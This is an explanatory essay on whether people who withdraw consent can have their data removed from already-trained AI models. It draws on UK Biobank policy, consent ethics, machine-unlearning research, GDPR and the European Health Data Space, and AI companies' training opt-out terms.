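# Withdrawing consent after data has been used to train an AI model

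## What a person can ask to withdraw, and how training turns records into weights

People who give data to a research study or a company can often withdraw their consent later. By then, a developer (the organisation or research team that trains a model) may already have used the data to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, partly in response to each person's record, so deleting the stored record afterwards does not change the model. Ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the developer only has to keep the data out of later models or must also change or delete the existing one.

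An email from UK Biobank prompted one group of computer scientists to work on the problem. A biobank stores samples and health data for many research projects, most of them unknown when people join. UK Biobank, which holds the records of half a million British volunteers, reminded researchers that participants may leave at any time and told them that some people had asked them to stop using their data. One recipient, James Zou, a professor of biomedical data science at Stanford University, had already trained a model on the data, as the journalist Pastis reported in *A.I.’s un-learning problem* (2023).

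Zou and three Stanford colleagues used the request to motivate *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019). The paper reprinted the email, pointed out that researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the same resource, and proposed a standard for deletion. If one of the *n* patients whose data trained a diagnostic model withdraws, the developer should update the model until it looks as if it had been trained on only the other *n* − 1.

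UK Biobank's rules still handle data and models separately. Under its withdrawal procedure, *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, researchers will lose access from April 2026 to files that include a withdrawn participant until they complete an update. Its AI policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, lets researchers keep and share a trained model, provided nobody can use it to retrieve or recreate individual participants' data. Neither document sets out what should happen to a model trained before a participant left.

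### Consent as a permission

Consent matters morally because it changes what other people may do. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025), a study of UK Biobank, quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's line that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (Healey, 2018) gives a more exact account. People have a claim that others leave their bodies and belongings alone, and others have a matching duty to do so. Valid consent cancels that duty for a particular act, so whoever performs the act no longer wrongs the person who consented. If the owner of a great painting lets someone burn it, burning it doesn't wrong the owner, but it may still be wrong. Similarly, a contributor, a person whose data went into training, can release a developer only from its duties to that contributor. The developer still has duties to relatives who share the contributor's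 genes and to the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

Withdrawal ends the permission, and the duty returns. People could have lived by a rule that made consent as final as a promise, which binds the person who made it even after a change of mind. Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent*, argues that the actual rule, on which present dissent overrides past consent, serves people better for two reasons. The first is that they can correct mistakes and act on what they have since learned. The second is that others can find out more easily what someone wants now than what that person agreed to long ago. The first reason seems especially strong for biobanks, since volunteers join before anyone knows which projects will use their data.

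But a returned duty governs what people do next. Dougherty describes a woman, Jessica, who asks for a fashionable tattoo that she will one day regret. The tattooist may go ahead, even though the mark will outlast her wish for it. In another example, Bethany lets a neighbour cut across her lawn and then withdraws her permission, so the neighbour must stay off the grass from then on. Training a model looks like the tattoo, because the developer acted with permission, finished, and left a lasting effect. Running the model afterwards looks more like walking across the lawn, if running it counts as using the contributor's data at all. Much of the disagreement about trained models is over whether it does.

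It is also unclear whether people can always withdraw consent to the use of their data. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that people can always withdraw consent to what others do to their bodies, because nobody has the authority to deny their future self the means of protecting their body. Sun limits the argument to bodies and accepts that property may differ, since a person who gives a present cannot normally reclaim it. Health data doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it describes a body but circulates in copies like property. Dougherty also accepts that contracts can fix consent in advance where one side relies heavily on it and the other has little to lose, as when a landlord lets a flat. A developer who has spent months on a model could claim similar reliance, but the claim is weak if contributors joined on the promise that they could leave whenever they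 liked. UK Biobank made its participants this promise, and they can choose anything from ending contact to having their samples and data destroyed.

### Objecting to a use that nobody agreed to

If a developer took a person's data without asking, that person has no consent to withdraw. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a facial recognition tool, without telling the people in them. Those people's complaint is against the training itself, which was wrong when it happened. The company cannot reply that it finished the training while it still had permission, because it never had permission.

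Many cases fall in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid only if the person had the capacity to decide, chose voluntarily and had adequate information. Barn doubts that UK Biobank's volunteers had adequate information. The documents they saw explained health research through examples of disease and treatment, but UK Biobank later allowed insurance firms to use the data to train algorithms that predict risk. If Barn is right, a participant who withdraws because of the insurers is objecting to a use that the original consent never covered, even though they signed it. That participant has a stronger case for undoing the training than someone who understood the use, agreed to it and later changed their mind.

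UK Biobank asks participants for consent to take part, but Barn explains that its legal grounds for processing their data are its legitimate interests and the public interest in health research. Withdrawing consent therefore ends the ethical permission but doesn't automatically remove the legal basis for processing.

### Five things that withdrawal can act on

A request to "stop using my data" could mean any of five things, and a developer can act on one without acting on the others.

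- Source records are the contributor's data as stored. Deleting them means finding every copy, which can be hard. Until mid-2024 UK Biobank let many researchers download de-identified data, that is, data without names and direct identifiers, and an oversight report from UK Biobank (2026) recommends removing the copies that researchers still hold, as far as possible.
- Future training covers every later analysis and training run. Under a future-use exclusion the developer leaves the record out of all of them, and existing models stay as they are.
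- Influence is the difference between the trained model and the one that would have resulted without the contributor's record. It lies in the weights.
- Outputs are what the model produces. A developer can block some of them with a filter or an instruction while the weights stay unchanged, which is output suppression.
- Continued use is the running, sharing or licensing of the model. The developer can end it for one purpose or for all, and can destroy the model.

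Deleting a record, removing its influence on a model and suppressing the model's outputs have different effects. Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on the weights of a model already trained on it, as Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) stress for hospital systems in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) attributes much misunderstanding about legal compliance to people treating the removal of influence and the suppression of outputs as interchangeable. Suppose a hospital retrains a model without the record of a patient with a rare disease, but a journal article about the same patient remains in the training data. The new model may still describe the case, even though the hospital has removed the record's influence. *Position* (2026) makes the general point that removing influence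 does not guarantee that a model will never produce a given answer. If the hospital instead filtered the original model's outputs, it could hide the description, but the record would still influence the model's other predictions.

Removing a record's influence also doesn't guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues note that a system could publish its whole dataset and still meet their definition of deletion, as long as it behaved after each request as if the deleted record had never been there.

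### Meaningful, feasible, verifiable

Each form of withdrawal has to pass three tests. It is *meaningful* if it changes something the contributor had reason to care about, which depends on why the person is leaving. In April 2026 UK Biobank discovered that de-identified participant data was on offer on a Chinese consumer website. Someone who left over that would care most about stray copies of the source records. Someone who objects to insurers pricing risk with a model would care about its continued use, and removing one record out of half a million would probably barely change the insurer's predictions. The reason for leaving can also arise late. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who tries a new model and sees no need to ask for deletion. She asks weeks later, after the developer has updated the weights several times, when she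 learns that the model is repeating her personal information.

A form of withdrawal is *feasible* if the developer can reasonably bear the expense, the time it takes and any loss of model quality. This depends greatly on the size of the model. Porter and colleagues recommend full retraining as the default for small clinical models. For large models, Pastis cites a reported remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that training the language model GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and no company will spend that much on each request.

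A withdrawal is *verifiable* if someone other than the developer can confirm that it happened. An auditor can check whether a file is still on a server, but because of how training works, it is much harder to check whether a record still influences a model.

### How training turns records into weights

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly runs records through the formula, measures how far the result is from the desired one, and shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. When training ends, the model can run on the weights alone, without access to the records.

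Some calculations are easy to undo. Suppose a researcher has the ages of five people, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and keeps only their sum, 250, and the count, 5. The mean is 50. If the 70-year-old withdraws, the researcher subtracts 70 from the sum and 1 from the count, then divides 180 by 4 to get 45, the exact mean of the remaining four ages. The researcher needs the withdrawn record to do this but none of the other four, because each age's contribution to the sum doesn't depend on the others. Ginart and colleagues list this kind of linearity among the properties that make deletion efficient, and methods for removing single records from linear regression models, which fit straight-line relationships, existed well before their paper.

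Most training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from wherever the last one ended. A model with a single weight is enough to show the difficulty. The weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record in turn:

$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{record} - \text{old weight})$$

The records are 4, 8 and 2.

| | Start | After the 4 | After the 8 | After the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
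| Trained on all three records | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Trained without the 8 | 0 | 2 | (skipped) | 2 |

Suppose the person who supplied the 8 withdraws. Without the 8, the weight would have been 2 before the last record, also a 2, and would have stayed there. The 8's true influence on the final weight is therefore 3.5 − 2, or 1.5. Training on the 8 originally raised the weight by 3, from 2 to 5, but subtracting 3 from the final weight would remove too much and leave 0.5. This is because the last step also depended on the 8. It lowered the weight from 5 to 3.5, which cancelled half of the original increase.

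The final weight is one eighth of the 4, plus one quarter of the 8, plus one half of the 2. Withdrawing the 8 removes its contribution of 2, but it also changes how much another person's record counts. The weight now includes a quarter of the 4 instead of an eighth, which adds back 0.5 and leaves the net drop of 1.5.

With one weight and three records, anyone can work this out or run the training again. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, may have billions of weights, and the size and direction of each training step depend on the current values of many of them. There is therefore no list of each record's contribution to correct. Ginart and colleagues write that, for many standard models, the only way to remove a person's data completely is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data, and for large models a single training run can take weeks.

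The final weight also depends on the order of the records. Training on the same three records in the order 2, 4, 8 gives a weight of 5.25 instead of 3.5, although nobody has withdrawn. Developers usually shuffle their records at random and often start from random weights, so two runs on identical data can produce different weights. Zachary Izzo, who worked with Zou on a later deletion method, said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to the Data-Deletion Conundrum* (2021) that with many complicated models, retraining without removing anybody can still produce a completely different model. A change in the weights is therefore poor evidence that a developer has removed anything.

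It also means that there is often no single "model without the record" to aim for, and Ginart and colleagues wrote their definition to allow for this. Call the training procedure $A$, the dataset $D$, and the dataset without person $i$'s record $D_{-i}$. A deletion operation $R_A$ takes the data, the trained model and the number of the person leaving, and returns a new model. It counts as deletion if

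$$A(D_{-i}) =_d R_A(D, A(D), i)$$

where $=_d$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The developer has to produce each possible model as often as honest retraining would have produced it, and need not match any particular one. Retraining from scratch always meets this condition, so the difficulty that remains is one of cost.

Ginart and colleagues found faster ways to delete records from *k*-means clustering, a simple method that sorts records into groups around central points. Each central point is the average of its group, so removing one record from a large group barely moves it. Across six datasets, their two algorithms handled deletions on average more than 100 times faster than rerunning the standard method, with clusters of similar quality. Pastis reported that the same shortcuts do not work for the more complex deep learning systems behind generative AI.

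## Why research participants may withdraw, and where biobanks set the limits

UK Biobank's promise that volunteers may leave whenever they like grew out of a much narrower rule in the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Code followed the trial of Nazi doctors and researchers who had forced people into extreme experiments. It let a person end an experiment on reaching a physical or mental state in which continuing "seems to him to be impossible". Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, stress how conditional this right was. Someone who could bear the experiment but had come to dislike its purpose had no right under the Code to stop it.

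The World Medical Association dropped the condition in its Declaration of Helsinki, which lets participants withdraw consent "at any time without reprisal". Many participants are patients, who may fear that a doctor will treat them worse for leaving. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, quote a newer wording of the Declaration that gives the same right. They also trace the right to withdraw at any time back to the Nuremberg Code, but the Code's text doesn't support that. The text fits better with Melham and colleagues' account of a right that grew by stages.

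The phrase "at any time" changed what the right to withdraw had to cover. A person who walks out of an experiment on their body has withdrawn completely. But a blood sample can stay in a freezer for decades, and copies of data can circulate after the person who gave them has died. Once the person's own participation is over, withdrawal has to be something that other people do with the samples and data.

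Two documents from the early 2000s gave participants the most say over what happens to their samples and data. In 2002, guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which represents biomedical scientists, gave participants the right to decide about future use of their material, refuse its storage and have it destroyed. Under UNESCO's International Declaration on Human Genetic Data (2003), researchers should deal with the samples and data of someone who withdraws "in accordance with the wishes of the person".

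CIOMS narrowed the right to withdraw in its 2009 guidelines for epidemiology, the study of disease across populations. Researchers must stop collecting new data about a person who withdraws, but they may keep stored samples and data if they told participants clearly at the outset that they intended to. Melham and colleagues suggested that the right might have passed its peak. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, on health databases and biobanks, also limits withdrawal. People may ask for their identifiable data and biological material to be withdrawn, but the Declaration applies this to future use. All these provisions concern samples and data. None of the passages that Melham and Rothstein quote mentions results already computed from them, which would include a trained model.

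### Whether the right reaches beyond the body

The passages quoted above extend the right to samples and data without arguing for it. *Withdrawal from Biobank Research* (2012) records that people have questioned the extension, including for stem cells and the tissues they come from. The doubt is reasonable, because someone who cannot leave a drug trial has to keep taking the drug, but people feel nothing while their blood stays in a freezer. Melham and colleagues cite Eriksson and Helgesson (2005) for the point that biobank participants face no direct physical harm.

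*Following the giant's paces*, a paper on biobank governance in China, reports a proposal to judge each withdrawal request by the harm that continued use could do to the person. It also reports the view that delinking, or cutting the connection between a sample and its donor's identity, should not be the only automatic response to a withdrawal. A harm test would handle leaks fairly well, since a participant whose data could be traced can point to a possible harm, but it would handle objections to a project badly. A volunteer who doesn't want to help insurers price risk can rarely show that the use of one sample will harm them, yet may have the more serious complaint.

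Other grounds for the right to withdraw still apply when research uses samples rather than people's bodies, though some support a stronger right than others. Participants still have views about which research to support, and can come to think that a project is wrong. This reason, autonomy, holds however well the biobank protects the data. Privacy is another reason, since the data describe the participant's body and habits, but it weakens as the data become harder to trace to anyone. Many people also regard their genes and medical history as part of a personal sphere that others enter by invitation, and may feel that unwanted research violates their integrity even if nobody ever learns who they are. Biobanks also depend on public trust, and people may be more willing to join if they know they can leave. Trust is the most practical of these grounds but supports the weakest right, because a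 biobank can keep people's trust by keeping its promises, even if it promises very little.

*The ethics of biobanking* explains how a person's rights over her body can extend to a sample taken from it. These rights work like ownership of a camera, which the owner can lend on whatever terms she likes, such as not using it in the rain. Similarly, a patient who lets a doctor take blood for a diagnosis has not agreed to its use in modern art. The argument requires only that the patient can set terms before the blood is taken, not that anyone can own blood or personal data, which is contested. If she can set those terms, the fact that she can't feel what happens to the sample doesn't settle whether she may later withdraw it.

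### Giving up the right in advance

If the right to withdraw belongs to participants, perhaps they can give it up. Melham and colleagues quote Holm (2011) for the modern view that participants can withdraw unconditionally and without explanation. They also cite Chwang (2008), who argued against an inalienable right to withdraw, meaning one that nobody can sign away.

*The ethics of biobanking* has useful examples here, although it uses them for another purpose. Suppose a woman asks to borrow a car on Sunday to visit a sick relative, and explains that she will make no other plans if the owner agrees. If he does, he commits himself to not taking the car back on Saturday night. This doesn't wrong him, because he knew the terms and could have refused. Or suppose a friend wants to borrow a camera for a yacht trip across the Atlantic, where satellite calls are possible but expensive. The friend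 has a good reason to ask for permission that won't change during the trip.

The paper argues that participants need not keep control over each separate use of their samples, because ordinary medical research doesn't offer such control either. Someone who joins a study that takes four blood samples cannot insist on giving only two, and must either accept the terms or leave. A biobank may therefore ask for one broad permission at the start. The paper assumes that participants keep a general right to withdraw from future studies.

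The same reasoning gives a biobank weaker grounds for asking people to give up that general right too. The car's owner knows about the trip and is committed only until Sunday, while a biobank volunteer knows neither the projects nor the end date. UK Biobank's consent form, as Rothstein and colleagues quote it, covers the use of a participant's information "even after my incapacity or death". A biobank also depends less on each volunteer's commitment than the borrower does on the owner's. *The ethics of biobanking* itself points out that researchers rarely need any particular participant, except perhaps where a disease is very rare, because somebody else will usually agree.

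Stem cell research probably offers a better case for a waiver. Pluripotent stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and laboratories can grow a line of them indefinitely. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) describes how laboratories can also send a line around the world and turn it into many derivatives. If the donor withdrew and every laboratory had to destroy the cells, all the work that depended on the line would stop. A donor who understands this and agrees to a fixed permission is in much the same position as the car's owner.

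A trained model is like a cell line because it is easy to copy and hard to recall. It is also like a biobank because it usually depends very little on any one person's data. A developer who asked contributors to waive withdrawal could therefore point to the difficulty of recalling the model, but could seldom claim to need a particular record.

### Three levels of leaving

A participant may want to end only some of their involvement with a biobank. UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal, which Melham and colleagues describe based on its participant materials.

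| Level | Contact with the participant | New information from medical records | Samples and data already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Researchers go on using them |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Researchers go on using them |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | UK Biobank withholds them from future research and destroys the samples |

The last level, "no further use", also has exceptions. UK Biobank warns participants that it may not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it has distributed, that it keeps some information for audit, and that it cannot remove information from analyses already done. For data, withdrawing at this level therefore prevents only future use.

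LifeGene, a Swedish biobank, uses the same three labels. It tells participants that it needs to keep "some minimal personal data" about people who withdraw, so that staff do not contact them again and so that it can study why people leave and whether their leaving affects the research findings. It stores this record outside the main database. People who lose touch have not withdrawn, so LifeGene continues to use their samples and data and keeps the links to their records.

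CARTaGENE, a Canadian biobank, describes a single kind of withdrawal, after which researchers can no longer obtain the person's samples and data from the bank, but those already in use "cannot be withdrawn from current or completed studies". The Public Population Project, a Canadian organisation whose template forms many biobanks have adopted, treats the destruction of samples as optional. Its template consent form contains only the general statement that a person is free to withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and a separate information sheet gives the details. People who sign forms with the same statement at different biobanks may therefore have quite different rights.

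The middle level, no further access, addresses a problem that Rothstein and colleagues describe. A healthy 25-year-old gives a blood sample and lets researchers follow her health records indefinitely. Years later the records include a mental illness, or domestic violence, and she would now refuse. But nobody asks her again, and she has probably forgotten that she agreed. Rothstein and colleagues consider the right to withdraw insufficient protection by itself, because it helps only people who remember their consent and act on their own initiative.

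They propose that US privacy rules limit researchers' access to future health records to a fixed period, such as five years, after which a biobank would have to ask again. Researchers would then get no new information about people who refuse or whom the biobank can't find, but they would keep the samples and data already collected, so the loss seems modest. BBMRI-ERIC (2025), a European organisation for biobanks, says that when data exist only because patients consented to their collection, patients should always have an effective right to withdraw and should be told about plans to reuse the data. It says reuse should also require fresh consent unless the data are anonymous.

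### What nobody can undo, and what biobanks leave alone

Melham and colleagues defend limiting withdrawal to future uses mainly by arguing that past uses cannot be undone. In their view, a biobank participant consents to a system of governance, in which committees decide who may use the material and for what, rather than to particular experiments. The biobank then passes data to outside researchers, who copy them, modify them and merge them into larger datasets, which can make one person's data very hard to trace. If a researcher has published a summary of many people's data, nobody can pick one person out of it or recall it from every reader. Melham and colleagues add that at least an archival record of completed research is necessary for integrity and audit, and they point to US government guidance on retaining the data of people who withdraw.

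This is convincing for published results. But Melham and colleagues extend the conclusion to projects that are still under way, where the biobanks' own reasons are different. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deletes data and destroys samples when someone withdraws, but lets ongoing projects keep the de-identified data and material they already have. HUNT says this "provides a reliable framework for collaboration partners" and guarantees that projects can finish. That may be a good reason, since researchers plan around the data they receive, but it is still a choice in favour of the researchers.

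UK Biobank has since shown that a biobank can remove people from projects in progress. Researchers now do most of their work on a cloud platform that the company DNAnexus runs for UK Biobank. From October 2025 they could voluntarily remove withdrawn participants from their projects, and DNAnexus was to start enforcing removal on 1 April 2026 by blocking the affected files. UK Biobank told researchers they would get at least two weeks' notice. Each withdrawal takes about one or two days. However, UK Biobank tells participants that it can't remove their information from analyses already done.

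Developers who say that data can't be withdrawn from a trained model may mean that it is impossible to remove a record's influence, just as it is impossible to remove one person from a published average. Or they may mean that removal would disrupt their work and that of their partners, which was HUNT's reason. The second meaning will often be the accurate one, because a developer who still has the data can in principle retrain the model from scratch without that record.

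### Copies outside UK Biobank's reach

Enforced removal had been in place for only about three weeks when UK Biobank suspended the whole platform on 23 April 2026, after finding participant data on sale online. As of June, it planned to keep the platform closed until it had a system for checking the files researchers take out.

Removal on the platform also does nothing about copies elsewhere. From 2012 until it restricted downloads in 2024, UK Biobank let tens of thousands of researchers on several thousand projects take copies of the data. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) gives figures for the copies that remain:

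- About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data.
- About 700 institutions have failed to confirm that they deleted the data, although their agreements have expired and still oblige them to do so.
- About 200 institutions have exemptions from the 2024 restriction, typically until the end of 2026.
- About 1,200 projects that had kept downloaded data under older agreements were still running in April 2026, and all are due to finish by April 2027.

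Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and researchers have sometimes accidentally uploaded UK Biobank participants' data with it to public sites such as GitHub. Anyone can then copy the data, and UK Biobank may never know who did.

UK Biobank can often trace a copy once it has found one. When it investigated the April listings, its analysts matched screenshots and extracts to particular research projects by comparing them with internal records. But its own monitoring had missed the listings, and it learned of them only from an anonymous tip. It also relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts of what had happened and had little opportunity to check them. The oversight committee now wants UK Biobank to audit deletions at the institutions that pose the greatest risk. Its agreements with researchers already allow such audits.

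These figures suggest that even deleting source records can be difficult, because an auditor has to know which servers to check. A participant who chose "no further use" in 2026 could be confident about the main database and reasonably confident about the platform. For the downloaded copies, they would have to trust hundreds of institutions that had not confirmed deletion when their agreements required it.

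### Promises that overstate the right

Because biobanks cannot fully control the copies, the wording of consent forms matters. In her doctoral thesis, *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science*, Kaaya (2025) examined how biobank consent documents from Finland and Germany present withdrawal. She also published the analysis as an article whose title raises the question of whether the right is "a weak right wrapped in empty promises".

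Her method draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people communicate more than they literally say. Listeners assume that a speaker is truthful, relevant and clear and gives enough information, and they use these assumptions to fill the gaps. Someone who hears "I've eaten some of the biscuits" concludes that some are left, although the sentence would also be true if the speaker had eaten them all. Consent forms can mislead in the same way. If a biobank tells participants that it will delete their data when they withdraw, and mentions no exceptions, most readers will assume there are none.

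Kaaya compared the relevant statements in each document with the applicable laws, guidelines and policies, then worked out what a reader without legal training would probably conclude. The German documents implied that the biobank would delete or anonymise all of a person's data. The Finnish documents confused withdrawing consent with a separate right to object under EU data protection law, and promised to remove all health-related data. Neither the law nor practice supported these assurances.

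Her objection is moral, and she doesn't conclude that the consent is legally invalid. She relies on the philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer's theory that consent makes an action permissible only if the parties reached it through a fair procedure. Participants don't need to understand every future use, but the biobank must not mislead them about what they are agreeing to. On this view, an exaggerated promise about withdrawal damages the original consent as well as disappointing the few people who later leave. Someone who joined because the form seemed to promise complete deletion may never have given morally effective consent.

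Kaaya analysed documents from only two countries and inferred what readers would understand rather than testing it. Her standard is still useful for AI developers. If a company tells users it will delete their data on request but doesn't mention the models it has already trained on that data, users may draw the same mistaken conclusion.

Melham and colleagues want biobanks to offer finer choices through an online system called dynamic consent. Participants could leave one kind of research while staying in others, or take a break and come back, whereas withdrawal is now irreversible. Kaaya doubts that this would give people much more control in practice, since European law lets researchers process some data on grounds other than consent. She suggests that biobanks may be more honest if they ask for a single broad consent, because they would then promise less. Both could be right about different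 biobanks. Finer choices are valuable where the biobank can carry them out, and UK Biobank's removal of people from live projects suggests that some can.

### How many people want the right, and how many use it

In one survey, most patients wanted a right to withdraw from biobanks, but support was weaker than the right's place in the ethical codes might suggest. For *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking*, Master, Claudio and colleagues (2013) surveyed 100 leukaemia patients at a Toronto hospital, most of whom had already given samples to its tissue bank. Of the 99 who answered the question, 62 (62.6%) thought they should have the right to withdraw their samples and health information.

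The Toronto patients seemed unsure of their answers. Six months later, 44 of them answered the same question again, and support in this group fell from 27 people (61.4%) to 23 (52.3%). Master and colleagues report that 77.3% changed their answer. That would mean 19 people switched from yes to no, 15 switched from no to yes, and only ten gave the same answer twice. So many changes seem unlikely, and 77.3% may instead be the share who did not change their answer. Either way, the group is too small to show that patients turn against the right as they gain experience of treatment.

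Most of the patients (62.2%) thought that the research institution owned the samples, and only 19.4% thought that participants did. Many therefore seem to want a right to withdraw something they don't believe they own, which fits the view that the right doesn't rest on property. Most (59.6%) also preferred to consent once, while 30.3% wanted to choose between types of study and 10.1% wanted researchers to ask each time. UK Biobank takes roughly the first approach, in which participants consent once and can withdraw later.

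Few participants withdraw. About 2,000 of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants, or 0.4%, have withdrawn fully since it recruited them, and about 10,000 have asked only for no further contact. News reports about insurers' use of the data led to 31 confirmed withdrawals, and reports about its use by researchers in China led to 166. After the April 2026 listings became public, UK Biobank received 276 withdrawal requests in a month. By 22 May it had confirmed 158, most for no further use. Nine people had changed their minds after hearing more, and 109 requests were still open.

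Low withdrawal numbers on their own could mean that participants are content, or that they have forgotten they joined, as Rothstein and colleagues suspect of many donors. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for UK Biobank's low numbers in the spring of 2026. It had just emailed or written to about 425,000 people about the listings so that they could decide whether to stay, and fewer than one in a thousand asked to leave. A reminder that researchers can see new entries in their medical records might prompt more people to leave than news of a leak of de-identified data did. But if the response were similar, research would lose very few participants to the regular reminders that Rothstein and colleagues want.

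## The view that stopping future use is enough

Some developers, privacy professionals and lawmakers think that when a person withdraws consent, the developer should only have to delete the stored record and exclude the person's data from future use. It could keep its existing models in service. Excluding people's data may have little effect on later work. At UK Biobank, so few participants have withdrawn that later projects will lose almost nothing by leaving them out.

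The first argument for this view is that a developer who trained a model with the contributor's consent did nothing wrong, and withdrawing that consent later cannot change the fact that the training happened. Other people may also depend on the model by then. A hospital may have tested it on its own patients and taught its staff to use it, and researchers may have published results that others can check only with the same model. The person who withdraws usually gains little from a change to the model. One record among 500,000 is 0.0002% of the data, so a model trained without it would probably give almost every patient the same prediction.

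Another argument for exclusion is that companies can guarantee and audit it today. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, makes this argument to privacy professionals in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model, is in Kota's view not yet reliable enough to count as compliance. Privacy teams therefore delete the source data wherever they find it and exclude the person's data from future training, but they do not retrain existing models.

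Kota attaches three conditions to this view: the original training must have been lawful, the request must come from a single person, and tests must show that the model is not memorising data, that is, storing particular examples in a form that somebody could reproduce. If all three conditions hold, retraining would do little for that person's privacy. If any of them fails, Kota would consider removing the data at a planned refresh of the model. Kota accepts that no regulator has yet tested the position in an enforcement case. The argument is about privacy, so it does not address a contributor's objection to what the model is for.

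### Past and future use in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in an amended form, also separates past from future use. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If the consent was valid, training that finished before the withdrawal stays lawful.

Article 17(1)(b) also requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data when they withdraw consent, unless it has another legal ground for processing the data. Storing data counts as processing, so a developer who relied on consent alone can't leave the file on a server. UK Biobank relies on other grounds, as Barn explained, so this duty doesn't arise when one of its participants leaves.

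Article 17(3)(d) makes an exception for scientific research, which lets an organisation keep data to the extent that erasing them would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. If one record in 500,000 makes no difference to a model, deleting the stored copy will rarely seriously impair the research. A developer could more plausibly claim serious impairment if erasure meant retraining an expensive model, but Article 17 could require retraining only if the weights themselves are personal data, which lawyers dispute.

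Starting in March 2029, the European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, will apply a future-only rule to health records. National authorities will issue permits for "secondary use" of the records, meaning purposes such as research and policymaking rather than the patient's own treatment. Records will be available by default, but under Article 71 anyone may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may later opt back in. The opt-out affects only permits issued afterwards, so projects with earlier permits keep the person's data.

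A permit for those projects can run for ten years, and the authority may extend it once by up to ten more. Suppose a company receives a ten-year permit in June 2029 to develop diagnostic models, and a patient opts out in July. The company could still train a new model on her record in 2038, or in 2048 if it gets the full extension. Her opt-out is weaker than a future-use exclusion, which would keep her record out of every training run after July 2029.

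Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) explain the rule in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, a non-binding document for the national authorities. They say retroactive opt-outs would damage the scientific integrity of results and prevent anyone from checking whether an analysis was correct. The point about checking is sound, because a researcher who wants to repeat an analysis from 2030 needs the data as they stood then. But an archived copy would be enough for that. The need to check old work doesn't explain why a company should be free to train new models on the record for up to twenty years.

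The regulation also lets member states override the opt-out for some public purposes. A public health body, or another organisation carrying out public health tasks, may then use the data of people who have opted out if it can't get equivalent data in time by other means.

### What developers promise

A recent robotics dataset applies the same approach to people on video. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) released 164 hours of recordings of robots working alongside people, so that other developers can train robots to share a room with humans. About ten employees of the team's institution appear in the recordings. If one of them asks to leave, the team promises to take that person's recordings down from the copies it controls within fourteen business days, exclude them from all later releases and remove them from its own training and testing. The team warns in the consent form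 that nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. The terms on withdrawal don't mention models that the team has already trained.

The usual arguments for only excluding the data from future use are weak in this case. If the ten people appear about equally often, each accounts for roughly a tenth of the recordings, which is not a negligible share. Retraining was also practical. The team ran all its training on a single server. It retrained one of its models for all six test tasks with the participants' faces blurred, to check that the public version of the data would work as well, and the success rate on each task changed by at most one trial in twenty. Since the team could retrain for that test, it could probably also retrain when a participant withdraws.

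AI companies make similar promises to their chatbot users, whose conversations they may use for training. The terms below come from Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as of May 2026. They cover personal accounts, and business accounts have separate terms.

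| Company | What stops when a user turns training off | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Future training runs leave out new chats and chats already stored | Models already trained, and runs already started, keep the data. Anthropic may still use chats that its safety software flags |
| OpenAI | Training leaves out new conversations | OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates a response, and on sessions in a programme for sensitive security work |
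| Google | Training leaves out future chats | Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, and may use recent chats when the user sends feedback |

Anthropic's exclusion covers more than OpenAI's because it applies to chats from before the user changed the setting. Anthropic also tells users plainly that trained models will keep their data. OpenAI's two help pages don't mention trained models, which could mislead users in the way Kaaya described. But Anthropic's exception for training runs that have already started is broader than the argument about past use can justify. A run may not yet have reached a user's chats when the user opts out, and leaving them out then might be inconvenient but wouldn't require undoing anything.

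### Weights that go back into the biobank

Under UK Biobank's AI policy, researchers who train a model on participants' data own its weights but must send them to UK Biobank as "derived variables". UK Biobank can then offer the weights to other researchers in the normal way.

The label doesn't suit weights very well. An ordinary derived variable, such as heart volume that a researcher has calculated from scans, has one value per participant, so when someone leaves, UK Biobank can delete that person's value and keep the rest. Weights have no separate entry for each person. Every participant in the training data may have affected every weight, so UK Biobank could not remove one person's influence by deleting a row.

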